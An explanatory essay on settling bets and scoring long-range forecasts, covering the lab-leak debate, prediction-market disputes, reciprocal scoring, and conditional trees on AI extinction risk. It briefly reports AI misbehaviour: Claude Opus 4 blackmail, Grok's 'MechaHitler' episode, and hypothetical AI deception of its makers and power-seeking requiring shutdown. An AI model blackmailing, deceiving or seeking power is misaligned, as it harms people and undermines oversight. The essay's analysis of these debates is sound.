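Both judges decided in Miller's favor. His best evidence was that the first confirmed patient sold goods at a Wuhan market that also sold live wild animals, and that half of the first 40 cases had links to the market. Wilf's side relied on the outbreak's closeness to the laboratory and on the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect human airways and which scientists hadn't found in its close relatives.

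Wilf's main complaint was about arithmetic. Miller had argued that a leaked virus had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at that market, because only about one in 10,000 residents worked there. Wilf replied that such extreme odds leave out the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and that a leaked virus would in fact have surfaced at the market 10% of the time. The probability then becomes

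> 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011,

which is 11 times higher. Wilf said that he had already made this kind of allowance in his own figures. He had counted the furin cleavage site as 20-to-1 evidence when he could have argued for a million to one, and he thought the judges had compared his cautious number with Miller's incautious one.

The general point is sound, but it may not have affected the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence and doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren got the same answer from informal reasoning as from his calculation. The mathematics did not produce agreement either. Alexander compared the estimates of the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer, and found that they spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's was the most extreme, and Alexander later accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments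 On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had meant it as a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

Wilf also thought that Miller's skill had hidden the larger picture. Miller had a prepared answer to almost every challenge, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Wilf now prefers written debates with more chances to learn what the judges are thinking. Written debates would depend less on memory and quick replies, though Alexander doubted that the format would have changed this result. More contact with the judges would help the judges catch mistakes but also give both sides more chances to lobby them. Wilf had already asked the judges to correct what he saw as errors in their written decisions, which delayed the announcement.

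The debate produced an answer within months and cost $10,000 in fees. Rootclaim lost but wasn't persuaded, and its updated analysis gave a leak an even higher probability than before. The debate also worked only because the two sides could agree on judges. Wilf had accepted a similar challenge about vaccines from the millionaire Steve Kirsch, and a year later the two were still arguing about judges. Marcus and Brundage could have the same problem, because their bet on AI also relies on a panel that both men accept.

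### A poll as the judge

A poll spreads the decision over more people. In August 2026 Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 from one or more anonymous supporters of the leak theory. They had bet that evidence released over about two years would lead superforecasters, who had favored a natural origin, to favor a leak. A new poll found about as much support for a natural origin as before. Miller had joined the bet and won a similar amount.

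Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a poll from around the time the bet began. Over ten weeks, 54 superforecasters posted more than 750 comments and put the chance of a natural origin at 74% and of a research accident at 25%. They didn't converge, and ten of them thought an accident was the most likely cause. Much of the disagreement was about whether Chinese officials had acted as if they were hiding a leak or as an authoritarian government would in any crisis.

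Polling superforecasters had some advantages over hiring two judges. One confused person couldn't decide the result, and the superforecasters had time to read and didn't have to respond to a gifted debater on the spot. But they considered the result of the Rootclaim debate among other material, so treating the two verdicts as separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice.

Alexander kept the terms secret to avoid biasing the result, which probably also made bribery harder. If the bet had depended on a simple majority of the 54, someone would have had to win over 18 more of them. The roughly $500,000 that Alexander and Miller won would have provided less than $28,000 for each, and any of them could have reported the offer. Bribing two judges would have been much easier. Alexander wrote that everyone involved had behaved honorably, so this protection was never tested.

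A larger poll isn't necessarily better. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 scientists from 47 countries, who also favored a natural origin, but the survey's completion rate was only 15%. If people with one view are more willing to answer, the outcome of a bet on such a survey depends partly on who replies.

Alexander admitted that he had bet only partly on the merits of the natural-origin theory. He relied at least as much on his belief that decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely comes out four to six years later, and that people rarely change their minds without it. A bettor who thought a leak was 60% likely, and that proof of a leak had a 10% chance of appearing within two years if there had been one, would have put the chance of a reversal in the polls at about 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. That bettor should have taken Alexander's side even when risking $15 to win $1.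 Someone convinced by Weissman's analysis could also have taken Alexander's side for this reason.

The outcome of the $250,000 bet is therefore weak evidence about where the virus came from. The bet measured how fast opinion moves, and the Metaculus question measured whether health agencies would speak. The superforecasters' 74% is better evidence than either result because they were at least trying to answer where the virus came from.

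A market can also stay open until there is proof. In the play-money market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* (King), the creator will declare an answer only when the evidence is about as strong as it is for human-caused climate change, and will otherwise leave the market open indefinitely. This removes the reward for betting that no proof will appear, but the price can still mislead if one answer is easier to prove than the other. Suppose a leak is 60% likely and would have a 10% chance of ever being proved, while a natural origin would have a 30% chance because someone might find the infected animals. If the market resolves, the chance that it resolves for a leak is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.12), or 33%. A trader who accepted these estimates should therefore sell at 40%, even though they think a leak is more likely than not.

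### Disputes on prediction markets

Prediction markets have to settle questions quickly and for thousands of strangers. Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, sends many disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake. This encourages people to vote for the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually but not always the true one. The system is somewhat like reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict another group's judgment.

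A Polymarket contract in March 2025 drew about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders who settled the dispute voted Yes, although the governments didn't sign an agreement until April 30. Users accused a large holder, who reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes, of forcing the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the terms, but it gave no refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure.

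The token holders could also have money on the contract they were judging. Penalizing those who vote with the minority does little to stop a voter with enough tokens to help create the majority, and it may push honest voters to vote the same way as that person.

When a published figure settles a bet, the outcome doesn't depend on a vote or on the public mood. In Bet On It's *I Win My French Terrorism Bet*, Bryan Caplan argues that almost everyone would have judged him wrong if he and his opponent had bet on whether terrorism and riots in France would be a "severe problem". They had agreed on a number of deaths instead, and by that measure he won.

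But a published source can be wrong, and a bet gives people a reason to falsify it. In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-month. The contract relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington. On the night of the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance, and the contract paid out as if the town had fallen. The change was gone by the next morning. The institute said that the edit was unauthorized and that it disapproved of people using its maps to settle bets. It didn't say that the editor was trying to win money, though the timing made many people suspect it.

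Requiring the advance to stay on the map for 48 hours would have prevented that false payout, because the institute's staff would have corrected the error first. The minerals contract needed a different fix, such as barring anyone with a position from voting on it. Such a ban is hard to enforce, however, because anonymous traders can hide their holdings behind several accounts.

### Choosing who decides

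Each method protects against some failures by accepting others.

| Method | Protects best against | Remains exposed to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by an official body | Pressure from the bettors | Silence, politics, a badly chosen list | Little money, possibly years of waiting |
| Two paid judges | Silence and delay | Bribery, shared errors, a better debater | $10,000 and about 200 hours for Rootclaim |
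| Poll of forecasters | One person's bias | Slow-moving opinion, shared sources | Weeks of work by dozens of people |
| Published count or map | Impressions and mood | Tampering, measuring the wrong thing | Almost nothing |
| Vote by token holders | Delay | Voters with money at stake | Little for each dispute, but losses for traders if it fails |

Some of these are too expensive for small bets. Rootclaim's fees were a twentieth of the $200,000 the two sides had at stake, but they would have been 25 times the $400 in the bet between Rees and Pinker. For small bets it makes more sense to name one trusted person at the start. Econlib describes a bet of $400 against $20 on whether a civil war would kill at least 1,000 Americans within a year at some point between 2018 and 2028. The bettors appointed Caplan as arbiter, partly because he had once had trouble getting a loser to pay. He may have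 to decide whether a conflict qualifies, since the deaths must occur in "what appears to be a civil war".

A single friend is a poor judge when strangers have $500,000 at stake, because either side would have only one person to bribe or threaten. Larger bets can use two methods in sequence. Rees and Pinker could have let health agencies decide if two of them endorsed the same origin by the end of 2022, and otherwise asked three virologists for a verdict. The agencies' silence would then only have delayed the result. The two men would still have needed three virologists they both trusted, in a field where many had already taken sides.

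## Scoring forecasts whose outcome is not yet known

Judges cannot settle a forecast of extinction by 2100 the way they can rule on a past event, such as where a virus came from. Each year of survival favors the lower estimates only slightly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score such forecasts early. They can pay forecasters for predicting one another, look for earlier events that would change people's estimates, or score the part of a forecast whose time has already passed.

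### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, an organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for questions that nobody can resolve soon or at all, such as how many lives a policy would save. The organizer can pay the prizes as soon as forecasting closes.

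A forecaster who wants the prize has to guess what other careful people will conclude, and often the best way to do that is to research the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But teams could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these would win if all three people chose it. The 500 million answer becomes the only sensible choice if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modeling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number.

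Karger and colleagues tested whether the prize makes people try by asking 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The accuracy group competed for prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates.

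Trying to match the panel therefore made people about as accurate as trying to predict the actual outcomes. But the panel in this experiment, with a median score of −0.87, was much more accurate than the participants, and the questions came with plenty of recent data. Nobody knows whether any panel has a similar advantage in forecasting extinction.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions whose answers can't be observed. In the summer of 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters how many American Covid deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they estimated that a package of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000 lives that year.

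Nobody can check that estimate directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If the other team's median was close to the combined one, a forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned less by forecasting that number than by forecasting 280,000.

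The theory behind the method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent and cancel out on average, so that adding forecasters makes the median more accurate. But more forecasters do not correct an error they all share, for instance because they all rely on the same epidemiological model.

A forecaster who notices the shared error has a reason to hide it. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so their answers fall between their own estimate and the median they expect. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction and expects the other group's median to be 0.38%. If the truth and the prize matter equally, they will report 1.69%. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, they will report 0.64%. The organizer would then see more agreement than there is. In a survey after the Covid exercise, seven of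 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

Karger and colleagues reply that it isn't useful to expect bias from people with strong records. That is reasonable for questions similar to those the records cover, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Their other safeguard is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This protects against overlooking facts, but not against all 50 people misunderstanding the article in the same way.

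A published median could make the problem worse, because anyone who joins a new panel on extinction can look up what superforecasters said in 2022 and repeat it. That takes less effort than the quick search in the pandemic example.

### The 2022 tournament and a pair of questions on Covid's origin

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict other people's forecasts as well as give their own. Asking for both gives people less reason to adjust their own estimate toward the group's. The institute found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

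One explanation for the link between low risk estimates and good predictions of others' estimates is that people with better judgment see less risk. Another is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If the median estimate is 1%, someone who believes 0% and assumes the group agrees will miss by one percentage point, while someone who believes 20% could miss by 19. Low estimates would then go with good predictions of others even if the high estimates were correct. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates and are used to working with group forecasts, which may explain part of the link. The near-zero correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates is a weak reason to doubt that skill at predicting others is a good substitute for a measure of accuracy.

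In 2021 the forecasting website Foretell ran a simpler version, now in the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a later project of the research organization RAND. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021) asked for people's genuine beliefs and was never going to be scored. The companion question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] What will be the consensus crowd forecast on October 1, 2021* (2021), asked what the average answer to the first would be when both closed, and forecasters were scored on their answers. The average ended at 35%. The 99 people who forecast it had together put a 64% probability on the correct band, 30% to 40%.

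That success required little insight into the virus, because the website displayed the current average throughout. Forecasters mainly had to judge whether new evidence would appear by October and how far it would move the crowd. They could answer both questions, and so could try to influence the result they were predicting. If the average covered 50 forecasts, four people switching from 35% to 95% would have pushed it just past 40% and changed the winning band. Foretell's staff asked participants not to do this and reserved the right to drop forecasts made in bad faith. Having separate groups answer the two questions, as Karger and colleagues recommend, would have made this much harder.

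Reciprocal scoring may be more useful alongside questions that do resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it to supplement ordinary accuracy scores and to judge which questions are worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute has taken a different approach to judging questions.

### Finding questions that would change people's minds

A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome and works back to nearer events that would raise or lower its probability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the outcome of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They asked 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. They then turned the interview answers into 75 questions.

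To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer should remove. Let p be the person's current estimate of extinction and c the chance that the nearer event happens. Let p₁ be their estimate if it happens and p₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Then

> informativeness = [c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)] / H(p)
>
> D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]
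>
> H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

D is the improvement in log score that the person expects from replacing the old estimate p with the new estimate q. H is the improvement they would expect from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. A question scores 0% if neither answer would change the estimate and 100% if the answer would settle whether extinction will happen.

One of the questions was whether AI systems would lock many people out of ordinary life by 2030. It would resolve Yes if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The current estimate has to be the weighted average of the two possible later ones, so if the event doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to

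> p₀ = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10)/0.995 ≈ 0.05%.

D is 0.53 bits if the event happens and 0.00022 bits if it doesn't, so the expected gain is about 0.0029 bits. Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would be worth 0.0114 bits to this superforecaster, so the question is 25% informative. But the superforecaster puts the probability of a No at 199 in 200, and a No would only halve an estimate that was already very low.

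The table shows the average informativeness of some questions. Seven or eight superforecasters, all skeptical of AI risk, and four to six experts answered each question.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
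| Developers have to shut down a costly power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts expect extinction-level pathogens to become possible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI that is both highly capable and aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet by 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The last question came from a forecasting website. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular ones from such websites. But even the best questions left more than 90% of the superforecasters' uncertainty in place on average. The averages also depend heavily on individuals. Without the superforecaster in the example above, the lockout question would have averaged about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

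If AI locked many people out of ordinary life, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction would rise 13-fold on average. But this average includes one person whose estimate would rise a hundredfold; three others would not change theirs, and one would lower it. The experts, who started at an average of 17%, would nearly double their estimates. For the experts, questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for later ones, so they expected to learn most of what mattered after 2030.

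The Forecasting Research Institute had similar difficulty when it brought the two sides together to find the sources of their disagreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative questions were fairly different for each side, and that AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities did not seem to matter much to the dispute.

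All these figures are people's predictions of how they would react, and those predictions may be wrong. Many forecasters at first gave contradictory answers, such as giving a higher probability to the nearer event and extinction both happening than to extinction happening at all. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to news about AI or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. The change was larger than superforecasters, on average, expected from most of the events in the study.

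McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to check whether they changed their estimates as much as they predicted. Even if they did, this would show only that they understand their own beliefs. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public in August 2024, which could at least give a larger sample.

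### Scoring a date before the event happens

Many AI forecasts give a range of possible dates, and part of such a forecast can be scored before the event happens. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out how to do this for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts of when rivers will flood. Each forecast covers seven days and should be scored even if no flood comes in that time, which is often the case.

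Let F(t) be the probability a forecaster gives to the event happening by date t. If the event happens before a cut-off date, the log score uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date. If it hasn't happened by the cut-off, the score uses 1 − F(cut-off), the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening by that date. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster spread that probability over later dates.

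Suppose Eve gave a 30% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 1,000 people by now, and Finn gave 5%. It hasn't happened. Eve's penalty is −log₂ 0.70, or 0.51 bits, and Finn's is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits. The difference of 0.44 bits corresponds to a ratio of

> 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36.

Eve therefore loses by about 1.36 to 1. If the accident had happened, and both forecasters had spread their probability evenly over the months before the cut-off, Eve would have won by six to one no matter which month it happened in.

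Another score averages the Brier penalty over every date up to the cut-off. If Eve's probability rose steadily from 0% to 30% and Finn's from 0% to 5%, their average penalties would be 0.03 and 0.0008. This score depends on when they expected the accident, so Eve's penalty would have been lower if she had put most of her 30% shortly before the cut-off.

Scoring only the events that have already happened favors forecasters who predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail. One forecaster made the best use of the available information, and another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too early. When Taggart and colleagues scored only the 21% of products that failed within four months, the second forecaster ranked higher. Including the products that were still working corrected the ranking. Likewise, grading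 AI forecasters only on milestones that have already arrived will favor those who expect everything early.

A median date can also be scored at a cut-off. One suitable penalty is half the gap between the median and the actual date, counting any date after the cut-off as the cut-off itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an Automated Coder. If the cut-off is January 2030 and no Automated Coder exists by then, their penalties will be 13 months, six months and zero. A median of 2090 would also get zero, because nothing that happens by the cut-off can distinguish it from a median of January 2030.

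Average dates can't be scored fairly in this way. Two forecasters might agree about every year until 2030, while one puts the remaining probability in the 2040s and the other in the 2090s. Their average dates would be decades apart, but no result by 2030 could favor either. For catastrophes, most forecasters also think the event may never happen, so they have no finite average date to report. The log score still works in that case, because "never" counts as "not by the cut-off".

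The cut-off can change which forecaster scores better. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failure too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one when scoring stopped at six months, but worse when it stopped at twelve. Forecasters should therefore agree on the cut-off before seeing the results.

### A 10% claim in 2030

Suppose a researcher says at the start of 2027 that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by the end of 2100, and a skeptic says the risk is practically zero. If the researcher spreads the risk evenly over the years, only about 0.4 percentage points of it fall before 2030, and survival until then would favor the skeptic by 1.004 to 1. If the researcher puts half the risk before 2030, the ratio would be 1.05 to 1, and a researcher who saw humanity survive to 2030 should lower the estimate for the rest of the century to about 5%.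 With all the risk before 2030, the ratio would still be only 1.11 to 1. Scoring forecasts early helps much more with events like the accident in Eve and Finn's forecasts, where the two sides disagree more about the next few years.

Reciprocal scoring could give a result in weeks. If a panel's median was 1%, the researcher would learn that other skilled people disagree, but not whether the panel had found a flaw in the argument or had all overlooked the same danger. By 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute should be able to check whether the people who best predicted other forecasters' estimates in 2022 were also more accurate on the next set of tournament questions. If they were, their lower estimates of extinction would deserve somewhat more weight.

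A conditional tree could change the researcher's own estimate the most. Suppose the researcher adopts the experts' average answers, giving the lockout event a 37% chance by 2030 and multiplying the extinction estimate by 1.9 if it happens. The researcher's 10% extinction estimate would then rise to 19% if the event happened and fall to 4.7% if it didn't.

The event would also test the two sides' forecasts of it. Superforecasters gave it an average chance of 16%, so a Yes would favor the experts by 2.3 to 1 and a No would favor the superforecasters by 1.3 to 1. But neither answer would show whether the experts were right to double their estimate of extinction risk after a lockout. A skeptic could admit misjudging the chance of a lockout and still see no reason to think one makes extinction more likely.

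## What scoring leaves out

### Choosing the questions

Forecasters can improve their Brier scores without getting any better at forecasting, simply by choosing easier questions. Suppose Gina could answer 20 questions. She knows enough about ten of them to say 95% but can only say 60% on the other ten, and she is well calibrated on both sets. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so she can expect

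The average score is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 on the easy questions, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 on the hard questions, and about 0.14 on all 20.

If Gina publishes only her answers to the easy questions, her expected score improves from 0.14 to 0.05. Hugo knows as much as she does about the easy questions and more about the hard ones, where he can say 70%. If he answers all 20, he can expect a score of about 0.13 and will look much worse than Gina.

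Comparing people on the same questions removes this advantage, but forecasters can still skip questions they expect to do badly on. Metaculus runs forecasting contests for AI systems, or "bots", and ranks them by the sum of their scores relative to other entrants. A skipped question adds nothing. In spring 2026, one bot that answered only 51 of the 297 questions finished 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus explains that a high average over a few questions may just be luck.

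People who warn about catastrophes also choose which of their beliefs to forecast. A researcher might believe that AI will soon pass a certain benchmark, that it will deceive its makers and that it will eventually kill everyone. Only the first belief makes a good one-year question, so only that one is scored, but readers may then give the researcher credit for all three. The same selection affects Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts and the AI researchers' grades for their own predictions.

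Forecasters can also put their effort into the wrong questions. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, is a former British Treasury adviser who argues in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that forecasters spend weeks on definitions while senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

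Easily measured questions are still useful. The tournament questions about AI benchmarks, for example, showed that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In a fairer test, each side of a dispute would choose half the questions, and everyone would have to answer all of them. Gina couldn't then avoid the hard ones, and a researcher couldn't avoid an opponent's questions about deception. But the questions would still need answers that both sides could observe.

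### Warnings without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't say when anyone will build it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, explains why by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, had foreseen nuclear chain reactions when he wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he couldn't have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

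Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI forecasts have been unstable. Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody may know when it will arrive until it is too late for governments to respond, and that governments must therefore act without knowing.

These are good reasons not to name a single year, but weaker ones for not giving probabilities. Szilard could have estimated a 10% chance of a bomb by 1942 and a 50% chance by 1950, which would have helped officials decide how much to spend. Metaculus forecasters did change their dates a lot, but we know this only because they wrote them down. Yudkowsky has also put dates on narrower claims, including his forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad.

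People who give dates risk their credibility. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post, predicts that the forecasts in *AI 2027* will fail even if given twice as long to come true, and that people who worry about AI safety will then look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland replied that he worried about this too, but had been pleasantly surprised that many readers judged the scenario by its general direction instead of its exact dates.

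A warning without a date can still turn out to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if someone built superintelligence with present methods and humanity survived. They could define superintelligence in advance to prevent a later argument about whether the AI qualified, for instance as AI that outperforms the best humans at all mental work and that people can no longer shut down. They would also need to say how long humanity would have to survive for the warning to count as false. But the warning can't be scored until someone builds such an AI.

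Critics therefore ask what the theory predicts about existing AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present behavior, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. They say they would expect such behavior from AI with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human failings, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way.

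Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI's friendly behavior, because companies train AIs to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could dismiss anyone's good behavior this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

If Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior as evidence for their theory, they must count some good behavior as evidence against it. Suppose their theory gives a 90% chance of at least one serious incident in a given year, and a rival theory gives 60%. A year with an incident favors their theory by 1.5 to 1 (0.9/0.6), and a year without one favors the rival by 4 to 1 (0.4/0.1). They can reasonably ignore polite conversation, since both theories predict it, but they can't ignore a long absence of the incidents they cite.

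A better test would address their claim that training has no simple, predictable relationship to the motives an AI ends up with. Researchers could train an AI, forecast how it will behave when it gains unfamiliar powers, and score those forecasts. If the forecasts stayed accurate as AI became more capable, that would count against the claim. Barnett and colleagues think training already shapes AI fairly predictably.

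Yudkowsky and Soares would still say that success with weak AI might not carry over to AI that could defeat humanity, where the methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many stages in between. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. Developers could find and fix problems at each stage. However, their view has the same weakness as the one they criticize, because evidence from present AI can't show that fixing problems in stages would keep working with superintelligence.

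A warning can also score badly because people act on it. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance of an AI disaster by 2035, governments ban the riskiest systems, and no disaster happens. The researcher gets a worse Brier score (0.09) than a skeptic who said 1% (0.0001), even if only the ban prevented the disaster. A forecast that applies only if there is no ban avoids this unfair result, but it can't be scored after a ban. Participants in the 2022 tournament had to guess which policies governments would adopt, and Williams suggests that future tournaments ask for separate estimates under different policies.

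### Reasons too dangerous to publish

An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads. Someone who wants to justify a high estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens may have to explain how an attacker could make one. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore kept its questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main part of the 2022 tournament. Williams reports that participants answered them in surveys before and after that part, without giving reasons or debating their answers.

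In the later survey, the biological-risk experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven of these experts answered, compared with 14 before the tournament. Without written reasons, readers can't tell whether the experts knew of a danger the superforecasters had missed or were just more pessimistic.

The teams did discuss less extreme biological questions, such as attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. Many forecasters argued that states had little reason to use a weapon they couldn't aim. That argument is safe to publish, but an explanation of how to overcome the problem may not be.

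I think the institute was right to be careful, because a detailed explanation could help an attacker, while a bare probability reveals almost nothing about methods. The lack of debate may not have changed the numbers much, since months of debate about AI changed few minds. But readers had no reasoning to check. A few vetted reviewers could read the reasons in private and report whether they were convinced, but outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers, which public scoring is supposed to make less necessary.

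### Whether forecasts change decisions

Even an excellent public score is of little use if nobody acts on it. Robin Hanson argued in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that better ways to record accuracy also need a public that respects the records.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. The fund had supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to bring forecasts into high-stakes decisions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put its 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The commenter thought this change would make the grants more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same standards as each fund's other grants.

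After the closure, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the post that had warned about crying wolf. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He cited about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity and hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, but saw little evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions. If forecasts were so useful, he argued, funders would mostly pay for answers to important questions instead of platforms and tools. His total is rough, and he agreed to correct it after the Swift Centre denied receiving millions.

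Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the most detailed reply in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. His clearest public example is Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's impact. Rosenberg says the institute was told that these findings played a role in the decision to issue the call, which cites the tournament.

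Rosenberg also says the institute has influenced AI companies' policies on which safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. One skeptic replied that the companies' policies aren't very good, and that advice from superforecasters, who see little risk of extinction, may have made them worse. He answered that the work mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and experts have so far tended to agree.

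Another commenter on the post later objected that saying a forecast informed a policy doesn't show that the policy improved. Rosenberg agreed that public evidence was needed and said the institute mainly shares its case studies with its funders in confidence. Those funders may have good evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

The public evidence therefore suggests that forecasts influenced at least one funding decision, but not that the decision turned out better. Decision-makers could provide stronger evidence by writing down their plans before seeing a forecast, then recording whether they changed their minds. In a larger study, researchers could give forecasts to a random half of the decision-makers and compare the two groups' results. An economist in the discussion said she was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

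Many accurate forecasts wouldn't change a decision. Suppose a funder will support a project if it has at least a 30% chance of success. A forecast that moves the estimate from 57% to 53% makes no difference, while one that moves it from 35% to 25% would lead the funder to reject the project. The Brier score measures the accuracy of both forecasts but not whether they affected the decision.

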